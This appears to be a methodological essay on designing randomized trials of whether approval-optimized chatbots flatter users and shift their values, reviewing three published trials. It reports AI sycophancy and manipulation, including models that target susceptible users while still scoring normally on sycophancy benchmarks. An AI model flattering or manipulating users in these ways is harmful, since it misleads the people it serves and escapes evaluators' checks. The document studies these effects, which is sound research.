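The correction would be an extra stage of training that rewards the model for contradicting mistaken users and for not praising weak work. C and D would both receive it, with the same examples and number of steps. C is needed because the correction itself may make a chatbot colder or more hesitant, and comparing D with C controls for that effect.

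If researchers compare participants' values after a washout, the effect of the approval reward is B − A without the correction and D − C with it.

| B − A | D − C | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | No drift | Overt sycophancy caused the drift, and the correction removed it |
| Drift | Similar drift | The approval reward changes people through something the correction misses |
| No drift | Drift | The correction made the chatbot's influence subtler and more effective |
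| No drift | No drift | The approval reward had no detectable effect |

The last pattern means little unless B was measurably more sycophantic than A. If it was not, the training failed and the trial did not test the hypothesis. If values drift more under A than under C, sycophancy that was present without the approval reward may be changing people, though a side effect of the correction could produce the same difference.

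Testing whether the correction reduces drift takes more participants than detecting drift. Researchers have to compare two differences, which involve four averages instead of two, so the number of people per arm doubles to about 31.4 / *d*², where *d* is how much the correction reduces the drift. If the approval reward causes a drift of 0.20 and the correction removes all of it, each arm needs 785 people. If it removes half, each arm needs 3,140. Adjusting for participants' values at the start would reduce these numbers.

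### Which version to compare with

In trials of prompted flattery, the choice of comparison can make an effect look large or small. In a hypothetical trial, people's preference for independence over security rises by 0.30 after months with a sycophantic chatbot, by 0.25 with an unmodified commercial model and by 0.10 with a neutral one. It falls by 0.05 with a challenging one. The effect of the sycophantic version is then 0.05 compared with the commercial model, 0.20 compared with the neutral one and 0.35 compared with the challenging one.

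Comparing a more sycophantic version with the unmodified model shows what would happen if a current product became more sycophantic. This comparison can miss a large effect if the product is already sycophantic, as the unmodified GPT-5.1 seemed to be in Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment. Comparing it with a version that challenges users gives the largest contrast, but part of the difference may come from being contradicted. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore made the neutral version their main comparison, to separate the effect of active affirmation from the effect of not being challenged.

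A neutral version is hard to make because users may take a neutral reply as approval, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did. If the version is made from a commercial model, it has also already been optimized for users' approval, and removing compliments from its answers does not undo any effect this had on which topics it raises or when it asks questions. The right comparison for approval-induced drift is the copy trained without the approval reward, even if that copy is still somewhat sycophantic.

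### Checking that the versions differ as intended

A *manipulation check* tests whether the versions differ as the researchers intended. Researchers can start with benchmarks of sycophancy, accuracy, length, warmth and hedging before recruiting anyone. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but they can miss the most important differences between versions. Williams and Carroll's manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, and any difference in scores disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible.

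During the trial, raters who do not know which version wrote an answer should score samples of the participants' real conversations. Dialogues with simulated participants are a poor substitute. Using a language model to check experiment logs, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found manipulative cues in 30.3% of a chatbot's answers when researchers had explicitly pushed it towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had done so less explicitly. Both rates were higher with simulated participants, probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation.

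An average over all conversations can still hide targeted flattery. If a chatbot flatters 2% of users in 90% of its answers and everyone else in 10%, the overall rate is 11.6%, barely above 10%. An arm of 400 people would contain only about eight of those users. Researchers should score flattery separately for each participant. They should also send each version hundreds of questions twice, changing only the description of the user, to see whether it answers a lonely or dependent person differently than a confident person.

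Participants' ratings show whether they noticed the difference in sycophancy. At the end of their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how much their chatbot had validated them and how much it had challenged them, then subtracted the second rating from the first. Asking earlier could have revealed what the study was about. Ratings can also detect unwanted differences between versions. Before their main trials, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate conversations on scales such as cold to warm and confusing to clear. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while coherence showed no such trend. If blind raters find more flattery in one arm but the participants there do not notice it, the manipulation has still worked, and flattery may be most persuasive when people take it for an honest opinion.

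### Versions that go out of date

A version that stays fixed during a trial falls behind commercial models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026, when their GPT-4o snapshot was already more than a year old. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on their ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched their Llama steered at λ = 0.28, so their unsteered version was less relationship-seeking than a typical new model.

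Scoring new commercial models with the same test every few months would show where they fall within the range a trial covered. This helps only if people respond similarly to different models with the same score, which researchers could check by repeating the trial with a newer model.

A developer could avoid the problem by assigning people to a training policy instead of a fixed version. It would maintain two lines of the chatbot and update both on the same day with the same new data and capabilities, but it would use approval signals to train the chatbot and choose releases in only one line. Nadia's chatbot would then improve over the months, as commercial ones do. The difference between the arms would be the effect of continuing to optimize for approval, including anything the chatbot learned from users' reactions.

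## How should a randomized trial be run so that its result can be believed?

Random assignment makes the arms of a trial nearly alike at the start. Over the following months, the arms can come to differ for reasons unrelated to how the chatbots were trained, such as participants using other chatbots, losing interest, or working out what the researchers expect. Suppose 4,000 people join a trial in which half get a chatbot trained with an approval reward and half get an otherwise identical one trained without it. They use it for twelve weeks, then stop for a twelve-week washout.

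### Recruitment and consent

Many researchers recruit through online platforms whose members answer surveys for pay, then screen the volunteers. For their live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881. Another 32 failed an attention check, which left 800. Screening before assignment doesn't bias the comparison, but the result then applies only to the sort of people who passed.

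Screening participants after assignment is more dangerous than screening them before. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, enrolled 2,539 people in a four-week trial of ChatGPT and analysed 981. They excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, or used text when assigned to voice or the reverse. All of these can depend on the version a person received. If flattery irritates some people and they write less, a message minimum removes them from the flattering arm only. Kirk and colleagues excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks before assigning anyone. A drift trial could also have everyone use the same plain chatbot for a week first, so that people who dislike daily sessions leave before assignment.

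Participants have to give consent without learning which version they will get. The consent form can explain that the trial compares chatbots with different conversational styles, that some agree more readily than others, and that nobody will learn their version until the end. It should also warn that months of conversation might affect how people see themselves and what matters to them, because participants can't consent to a risk they don't know about. Both arms read the same warning, so any expectation it creates should be about equal across them. Participants also need to know who will read their conversations. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers removed identifying details before passing the data to their partners at MIT.

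An ethics committee would probably want to exclude people with recent psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and it would be right to. But the models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated feedback behaved worst towards susceptible users, so a trial without such people could find no drift because it left out those most at risk.

### Baseline and assignment

Researchers should measure values and self-concept before assigning participants to groups, since a later baseline already contains part of the effect. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness before the trial but took their starting scores for emotional dependence after a week of use, because people can't depend on a chatbot they haven't used. Even so, if a version of the chatbot raised dependence by 0.3 points in the first week and 0.1 over the next three, adjusting for that baseline would leave an effect of roughly 0.1 instead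 of 0.4. Studies of values can avoid this problem because people's values can be measured before they use the chatbot.

Once the baseline answers are stored, a computer should randomly assign participants to the arms, so that neither they nor the staff can influence the assignment. It can first group people by age and by how much they value independence over security, then split each group evenly between the arms. Staff who deal with participants shouldn't know who has which version of the chatbot.

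Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the differences that were assigned at random. Kirk and colleagues ran one trial with conversations every weekday for four weeks and another with a single session. They randomly assigned people to versions within each trial, but not to the trials themselves, so they call comparisons between the two trials non-causal. A trial meant to test whether twelve weeks change people more than three has to assign the length of exposure at random too.

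### Participants' other chatbots

Participants will probably keep using their usual assistants during a trial, which reduces the difference between the arms. Suppose the approval-trained version flatters in 60% of its answers, the comparison version in 10%, and people's own assistants in 30%. If participants in both arms have half of their conversations with their own assistants, they see flattery in 45% and 20% of answers, a gap of 25 points instead of 50. If the effect shrinks in proportion, detecting it takes four times as many people.

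The best way to keep participants from returning to their usual chatbot is to make the study's chatbot good enough to replace it, with web search, file uploads and a phone app. People quickly return to familiar tools. In a pilot for *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on how people check information, participants abandoned the search button the researchers had built and went to Google. The team therefore used a browser extension that recorded which tab was active, showed participants the recorded addresses and let them delete any they wanted to keep private.

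A list of web addresses shows that Nadia opened another chatbot but not what it told her. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that sends each exchange with a chatbot to a second language model, which checks for problems such as flattery. The test covered the everyday conversations of 45 frequent users for two weeks. The extension also displayed warnings, which a drift trial would have to switch off. One participant who noticed the flattery reported putting less emotion into prompts, although across the study greater awareness didn't necessarily produce visible changes in behaviour. Browser extensions miss conversations in phone apps, so researchers would need to ask participants about those every week.

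Another approach lets participants keep using their own assistant but changes the text they see. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a plugin that adds or removes warning labels in a participant's social media feed, randomized by person or by post, without changing the platform. A similar plugin could remove compliments from a commercial chatbot's answers for half the participants, while everyone keeps their saved history and usual features. But the plugin can change only the displayed text, so this design tests the effect of compliments, not of approval optimization.

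Researchers can check whether the replacement resembles the original by asking participants the same questions about both. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed 139 people who had shown proof of using an AI companion. They rated their own companion and then, over four weeks, a generic study bot, to show whether the gap between the ratings changed. A further arm could carry on as before. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 60 people were to use the internet and AI as they normally would. Such a group shows how much scores change in ordinary life, but it differs from the other arms in too many ways to isolate the effect of approval.

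### Fixed or free use

Most trials prescribe the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to complete 12 sessions in three weeks, each with 7 to 20 turns, on topics they chose from a list of 16. The researchers built the list around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattering and neutral answers differ most on such topics. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the trial may overestimate the effect on people who mostly ask chatbots for things like recipes.

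Prescribed sessions also reach people who would never have such conversations by choice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which participants said, at the start and end, whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for talking about personal issues. A drift trial should record this preference at baseline and estimate the effect separately for those who would have confided in a chatbot anyway.

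Fixing the amount of use causes the greater loss. Suppose that when both arms talk for 20 minutes a day, the approval-trained version moves a value by *d* = 0.10. When participants choose how long to talk, they spend 30 minutes a day with that version and 20 with the other, and the difference grows to 0.15. The fixed trial correctly measures the effect at equal use, but it leaves out the drift that arises because flattery keeps people talking. Since developers may select versions partly for return visits, 0.15 is closer to the effect of approval optimization on users.

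If people can talk to the chatbot for as long as they like, the main analysis should not adjust for their minutes of use. Fang and colleagues made this adjustment in their main models, although daily use differed between versions, from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 with an expressive voice. The adjustment compares people who spent equal time. In the example above, someone who talks to the plain version for 30 minutes is unusually keen, while someone who talks to the flattering version for that long is average. These two people differ in more than their chatbot, so the adjustment brings back the self-selection that randomization had removed.

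A trial with enough money could cross the two designs. Half the people with each version would use it for a fixed 20 minutes every weekday, and the other half would use it as much as they liked, with no minimum. Fang and colleagues asked for at least five minutes a day and set no upper limit, and participants averaged 5.32 minutes. Many seem to have aimed only to meet the minimum, though individual averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes.

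### Monitoring and stopping rules

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about distress, which people notice, but much less so about flattery, because a participant who believes the chatbot when it calls her plan brilliant has no reason to press the button.

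A trial of value drift needs monitoring that doesn't rely on participants to report problems. Fang and colleagues checked daily usage for extreme values and found none. Software could also flag conversations about self-harm, stopping medication or secret missions, and pass them to a clinician who takes no part in the analysis. The clinician could contact the person, switch them to a safer version of the chatbot or end their sessions. Both versions of the chatbot could also suggest talking to someone else before any irreversible step, such as resigning. This might weaken the effect under study, but leaving it out would be hard to justify.

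An independent committee should be able to stop the whole trial under rules fixed in advance, such as stopping if one arm has a set excess of serious incidents. The committee needs to know which version each participant has, but the researchers don't need to. It should base its decisions on harm, not on the value scores. If researchers test those scores at the 5% level on five occasions as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false positive rises to about 14%, so any early look at the main outcome needs a stricter threshold.

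### Questionnaires that don't reveal the hypothesis

Participants who guess what the researchers expect may answer accordingly, a problem known as *demand effects*. This matters most when participants in one arm guess more often than those in the other, which could well happen if people notice the flattery. Researchers should therefore mix the questions about values with others about sleep, news, shopping and work, in a survey they describe to participants as being about daily life. Questions about how much the chatbot praised participants should come last.

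After the last questionnaire, researchers can ask participants what they thought the trial was about. If the effect appears only among those who guessed correctly, a plausible explanation is that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Dropping the correct guessers from the main analysis would be a mistake, however, because the chatbot's flattery may have helped them guess, in which case the trial arms would lose different kinds of people.

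Answering questions about their values every few weeks may itself make participants think about those values. To test for this, researchers can have a random quarter of each arm skip the questionnaires during exposure, then compare their final scores with everyone else's.

### People who leave

Some participants will drop out because they find the flattering version unbearable, and others because they find the plain one cold. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the chatbot arms did not complete it, with no reliable difference between versions. Kirk and colleagues kept 91.2% of those who had started, also with no difference between arms. Equal dropout rates are a good sign, but they don't guarantee that the remaining participants are comparable. Each arm could lose 10%, with sceptics leaving the flattering arm and people who crave approval leaving the plain one.

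Researchers should analyse everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they do afterwards. Statisticians call this *intention to treat*. If Nadia stops using her version after two weeks, her June answers still count towards it. This keeps the comparison fair, although it makes the estimated effect smaller than the effect on people who persist. The analysis needs Nadia's June answers, so the trial should keep inviting and paying people to complete questionnaires after they stop using the chatbot.

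Some participants will drop out. Ibrahim and colleagues used a method that assumes dropouts would have scored like remaining participants with similar recorded answers. Kirk and colleagues checked their results with *inverse-probability weighting*, which gives more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left. Neither method helps if people left because of a change nobody had recorded.

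Calculating bounds shows how much missing participants could change the result. Suppose 10% of the approval arm and 15% of the comparison arm are missing, and that among those who remain, the approval arm scores 0.10 standard deviations higher. Suppose also that the missing people differ from those who stayed in their own arm by up to 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. In the worst case for the hypothesis, the approval arm's average falls by 0.03 and the comparison arm's rises by 0.045, which leaves a difference of 0.025. In the best case, the difference is 0.175. The difference would disappear if the missing people scored 0.4 lower than those who stayed in the approval arm and 0.4 higher than those who stayed in the comparison arm. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, but these figures don't include chance error.

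Readers also need to know what happened to everyone who enrolled. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current reporting standard for randomized trials. According to its companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the standard consists of a checklist and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. For the trial by Fang and colleagues, such a diagram would account for the 1,558 people who enrolled but don't appear in the analysis.

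### Washout, final measurement and debriefing

During the washout, the researchers withdraw both versions. They can't expect people to avoid other chatbots for twelve weeks, and outside use may differ between the arms. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to companion-like versions reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. If flattered participants likewise seek out another flattering chatbot, their exposure continues, and a lasting difference between the arms wouldn't show that the change outlasts exposure. Offering everyone the same plain assistant, while still recording outside use, reduces this problem and gives people a reason to stay in touch. In the single-session trial, 86.5% came back after a month without any contact with the study's AI, and more would probably drop out over twelve weeks.

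The last day of exposure is a poor time to measure values, because participants may be sad about losing access to the chatbot and that could affect their answers to a questionnaire about what matters in life. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they were that their conversations had ended. The average rose over the month, mainly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose access. This is another reason to take the main outcome from the end of the washout.

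Debriefing has to wait until after that measurement, unless a participant's safety requires it earlier. The debriefing in *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, explained the random assignment, described the versions, and stated that the AI's behaviour was designed for the experiment and didn't reflect how commercial systems are designed. That reassurance would be misleading in a trial of flattery, because Cheng and colleagues found that leading commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the deliberately sycophantic version in their study did.

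In an honest debriefing, the researchers would tell Nadia which version she had, show her examples of flattery from her own conversations, and warn her that her usual assistant may do the same. They should ask whether she now wants to reconsider any decision she made, and offer her someone to discuss it with. She should be free to withdraw her data. The researchers would report how many people in each arm withdrew their data, because those who feel deceived may be the ones who changed most.

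### What to preregister

To limit chance findings, researchers should name one primary value outcome and one primary self-concept outcome before the first participant joins. For people who face a decision like Nadia's, the value outcome could be how far they put independence above security on the PVQ-RR at the end of the washout. The self-concept outcome could be how far they overestimate their score on a test of work skills. Researchers would register the prediction that both end up higher in the approval arm, along with the exact statistical model, including the adjustment for baseline.

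A trial with two primary outcomes has two chances of a false positive. The *Holm correction* limits this risk by requiring the smaller *p*-value to be below 0.025 and, if it is, the larger to be below 0.05. Values of 0.02 and 0.04 would both pass, while 0.03 and 0.04 would both fail. Ibrahim and colleagues applied the correction within each hypothesis's set of comparisons between versions. A registration has to define these sets in advance because the correction covers only the tests inside them.

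Even careful plans leave gaps. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered that all their main models would adjust for baseline scores, but they dropped the adjustment for one outcome because the first questionnaire had asked about AI chatbots in general and the later ones about the participant's own. They disclosed this and showed that the conclusion was the same either way. Their plan also didn't specify how to calculate *d*, and the paper uses two conventions. A drift trial must specify the calculation in advance, because flattery might widen the spread of scores, and dividing by a wider spread makes the same shift look smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation at baseline is safer.

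Finally, researchers should state the smallest effect that would matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who begin to feel "slightly better" at a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Nobody has established such a threshold for values. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used *d* = 0.10 for changes in people's views on norms, but reported finding no clear substantive basis for a threshold. The same figure has some justification for values, because it equals nearly five years of change at the fastest average rate in the 11-year Dutch study. A change that only half the participants' friends could detect would be a better standard, if somebody measured it.

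### From "not significant" to "smaller than 0.1"

A nonsignificant result may mean that any effect is too small to matter, or that the trial was too small to detect one that does. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to distinguish these cases. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but data can rule out effects larger than a chosen bound. With a bound of 0.1, researchers test whether the result is surprisingly low for a true effect of +0.1, and whether it is surprisingly high for a true effect of −0.1. If both results are significant at the 5% level, they can treat the effect as smaller than 0.1 in either direction. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1.

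Suppose a trial finds a difference of *d* = 0.03. With 400 people per arm, the standard error is 0.071 and the 90% interval is 0.03 ± 1.645 × 0.071, or −0.09 to 0.15. The upper end is above 0.1, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 people per arm, the same difference has a standard error of 0.032 and an interval of −0.02 to 0.08, which rules out an effect of 0.1.

| People per arm | Observed *d* | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
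|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.17 | −0.09 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.08 | Smaller than 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.17 | An effect, perhaps above 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.07 | An effect, but smaller than 0.1 |

The 95% interval is used for the usual test of whether the effect differs from zero. The last row shows an effect that is statistically significant but too small to matter by the registered standard.

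Published results can be read in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of sycophancy on how people rated themselves against the average person (*d* = 0.06, *p* = 0.263). These figures imply a standard error of about 0.054 and a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.15, which extends past a bound of 0.1, so the result is inconclusive. Kirk and colleagues reported that the effect of companion-like versions on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which is well inside the bound.

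According to Lakens, a bound of 0.1 requires 1,713 people per arm for an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero. If 15% of participants are lost, each arm has to start with about 2,015. Adjusting for baseline measurements lowers the number needed, and a small true effect raises it.

A badly run trial can also pass an equivalence test and make approval optimization look harmless. If participants use other chatbots, skip sessions or are given versions that hardly differ, the measured effect shrinks towards zero. A claim of equivalence should therefore be believed only if the records show that the groups received different amounts of flattery for the whole twelve weeks.

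### Movements in opposite directions

Even a precise average near zero doesn't rule out drift, since flattery may strengthen whatever each person already valued. The trial can test for this with the model

final = *a* + *b* × baseline + *c* × version + *e* × version × baseline

Here the baseline is how much more a person values independence over security than the average participant does, and version is 1 for the approval-trained chatbot and 0 for the other. The average effect of the approval-trained version is *c*. If *e* is positive, people who used that version ended further from the middle, on the side where they started, than people who started in the same place but used the other version. When researchers express the baseline in standard deviations, detecting an *e* of 0.1 takes about as many people as detecting an average difference of 0.1.

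Regression to the mean makes the comparison arm indispensable here. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people with high loneliness scores at the start tended to score lower after four weeks, and the most sociable became less so. The researchers acknowledge that regression to the mean or the limits of the scales could explain this. In a drift trial the pattern might look like this:

| | Baseline | End, comparison version | End, approval-trained version |
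|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards independence | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Leans towards security | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flattery strengthened each person's leaning by 0.2 compared with the other version, although the averages are identical. Someone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that flattery had made people more moderate.

Measuring each person twice at baseline makes the result easier to interpret. Researchers use the first measurement to decide which way a person leans, and count change from the second. Suppose Nadia's usual score is +0.6, but a good mood lifts her first score to +1.0. If researchers counted change from that score, she would appear to lose 0.4 by June even if her views stayed the same. Her second score will on average be +0.6, so counting from it removes this apparent loss on average. The registration should define change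 away from baseline in this way and state how the analysis will treat people who lean neither way or who start at the end of the scale and can't move further.

Researchers can also group participants by how each one changed over time. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less over the month while growing sadder at the end of each week's conversations. That share alone proves little, because their method counted even the slightest change as a rise or fall. The difference between chatbot versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a companion-like version, about one extra person showed this pattern.

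A person's plans may also conflict with her values. In January Nadia ranked a secure income above independence, yet every day she told the chatbot that she wanted to leave the hospital. A chatbot that agrees with her will support that plan, which may push her away from her baseline value. In the model above, she would then count as evidence against strengthening. Before assignment, researchers should therefore also ask participants which way they lean in the decision they expect to discuss, and preregister a separate test of whether participants' values moved in that direction.

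## What have the three- and four-week trials found?

Three large randomized trials have followed people through three or four weeks of repeated conversations with a chatbot. None measured values or questioned participants again weeks after the conversations ended, so they could not have detected value drift. They do show how quickly regular use changes other things, such as whom people ask for advice, and one measured parts of self-concept.

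Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, and gave a fourth group no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 to five strengths of relationship-seeking. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised version) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that compared different ways of talking to ChatGPT.

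| What varied | People | Exposure | Main outcomes | Self-concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,364 US adults | 12 conversations in three weeks | Preferred source of advice, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, self-ratings | Measured |
| Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | 2,028 UK adults | A conversation every weekday for four weeks | Liking, attachment, well-being, beliefs about AI | Not measured |
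| Text or voice, topic | 981 people | Daily conversations for four weeks | Loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence, problematic use | Not measured |

In all three trials the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour directly, so none of the trials tests whether approval optimization makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the next step, whether repeated sycophancy changes people. Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of a companion-like manner, which made their model more sycophantic as a side effect. Fang and colleagues varied neither, and their trial is relevant mainly for what it suggests about heavy use.

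### Asking a chatbot instead of friends

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 adults who matched the US census in age, gender and ethnicity. Each week, those who used a chatbot reported how inclined they were to take personal problems to it rather than to close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but the sycophantic version reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral version (*d* = 0.19).

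The difference appeared early and held steady for all three weeks, whereas value drift builds up with exposure. This pattern looks more like a response to whichever chatbot a person is using at the time, and the difference might disappear once they switch. The question was also about one particular chatbot. If Nadia takes her career plans to a chatbot because it is more pleasant than her brother, she may still care about him as much as ever.

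People in the sycophantic arm were also less satisfied with their social interactions than people in the neutral arm (5.51 vs. 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20). This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not a main prediction. Participants did not spend less time with other people (*d* = −0.03).

One possible explanation is that a chatbot that always takes the user's side lowers their opinion of the people they quarrel with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who talked to the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. But a single conversation may be too little to produce this effect.

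The researchers prefer another explanation, that the chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants in the neutral arm felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic arm the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomly assign how understood participants felt. Someone who had argued with her friends that month would probably report both lower satisfaction and a narrower gap, so the 41% may partly reflect events outside the trial.

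Another result may matter more for someone like Nadia. Participants in the sycophantic arm reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice than those in the neutral arm, although they felt no more certain of their own views. If flattery makes people readier to resign, move or end a relationship, it could change their values indirectly, but a three-week trial is too short to show this.

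Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can have "lasting effects even on the median user". The effects lasted through three weeks of use, but the final survey came at the end of those weeks, so it is unknown whether participants had returned to their friends for advice a month later.

### How the appeal of a warm chatbot changes

Approval optimization depends on users' preferences, and Kirk and colleagues found that these change with use. Their participants talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation. At first, they rated the two relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement, out of 100, than the two distant versions. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

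Kirk and colleagues attribute this to two changes of about equal size. People got used to the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or 3.2 points between the first conversation and the twentieth. They also warmed to the distant versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 points over the same period.

A developer who relies on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot a month later. In the final experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the three versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful. This supports the claim that approval favours sycophancy, but a pleasant manner has its greatest advantage in a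 trial this brief.

Sycophancy may keep its appeal longer than warmth. Throughout the three-week trial, people rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants never found the relationship-seeking versions reliably more helpful than the distant ones, even at the start. A user who tires of a chatbot's jokes and simulated feelings might still value its agreement, because agreement can be mistaken for good advice.

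People preferred the version steered halfway towards the relationship-seeking end (λ = 0.5) to the one steered all the way, and most measures of attachment also peaked around there. A developer who optimizes for approval would therefore tend to end up near the strength that produces the most attachment. A trial that compares only a very warm version with a very cold one could also underestimate the effect of the products people use.

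### What a month did to attachment

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment once a week on 100-point scales. Compared with distant versions of the chatbot, relationship-seeking versions made people feel more understood (by 10 points), sadder when the week's conversations ended (6 points), more reliant on the chatbot (3 points), and more comfortable telling it personal things (2 points). People also saw these versions more as a friend and less as a tool (14 points).

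Over the month, end-of-week sadness rose by about 2 points a week in all versions, and somewhat faster in the relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. Their data give this comparison some support, but most of the rise came just before participants lost access.

Other signs of attachment weakened. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking versions. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the same feeling grew over time, most with the sycophantic version. The two trials used different models and questions. Kirk and colleagues averaged ratings of being understood and feeling connected, and half of their participants spent the month debating British policy with a chatbot that always argued in favour of the proposal. Any of these differences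 could explain the conflicting results, so it is too early to say that people generally become more attached to a chatbot the longer they use it.

Kirk and colleagues also observed behaviour by letting participants either leave at the end or spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Relationship-seeking versions did not receive more farewells on average than distant ones, partly because farewells were also common with the coldest version. People who had talked to that version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards (15.8%, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the others).

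The closest result to a general change in outlook concerns beliefs about AI. After four weeks with relationship-seeking versions, people were more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, by 5 points out of 100. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so the change extended beyond the chatbot they had used. Value drift would require a similarly general change in values. But the belief that a machine can suffer is a belief about the world, and a person can adopt it without caring any more or less about suffering.

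### People who chose to talk more

Fang and colleagues assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

The researchers detected no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the conversations differed between groups. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it tended to show more dependence and problematic use.

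Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so a link between heavy use and worse outcomes does not show that heavy use harms people, or that a chatbot trained to keep them talking does. Suppose that Nadia's closest colleague leaves in the second week of such a trial. She feels lonely, talks to the chatbot for twice as long and reports more loneliness at the end. The chatbot may not have contributed to her loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely she was before the trial would not solve this, because her colleague left after it began.

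Random assignment provides a partial check on whether use itself is harmful. People assigned to the engaging voice used the chatbot for nearly two minutes a day longer than people assigned to text, for reasons unrelated to how lonely they were. If extra use were very harmful, the voice group should have ended up worse off, but it was not detectably worse off. This is only mild evidence against harm, because the difference in use was small and the voice may have had benefits that offset the harm.

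The correlation is still a reason for drift researchers to be careful about averages. If a small group of heavy users changes, a trial in which most people talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day will include few of them, and each will have little effect on the average.

### How small an effect the trials could detect

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy had no detectable effect compared with the neutral version on two measures of self-concept, intellectual humility (*d* = 0.01) and how far people rated themselves above the average person (*d* = 0.06). Interpreting these results requires knowing how small an effect the trial could have detected.

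Dividing 1,364 people equally among four groups gives 341 per group. The smallest effect that a comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.80 × √(2/341) = 0.21.

The trial would have had only a 26% chance of detecting an effect half that size (0.10).

Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted both outcomes for scores before the trial. If the earlier and later scores correlate at *r*, this shrinks the smallest detectable effect by a factor of √(1 − *r*²):

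| Correlation *r* | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting *d* = 0.10 | People per group needed for *d* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.21 | 26% | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 33% | 1,180 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 45% | 800 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 85% | 300 |

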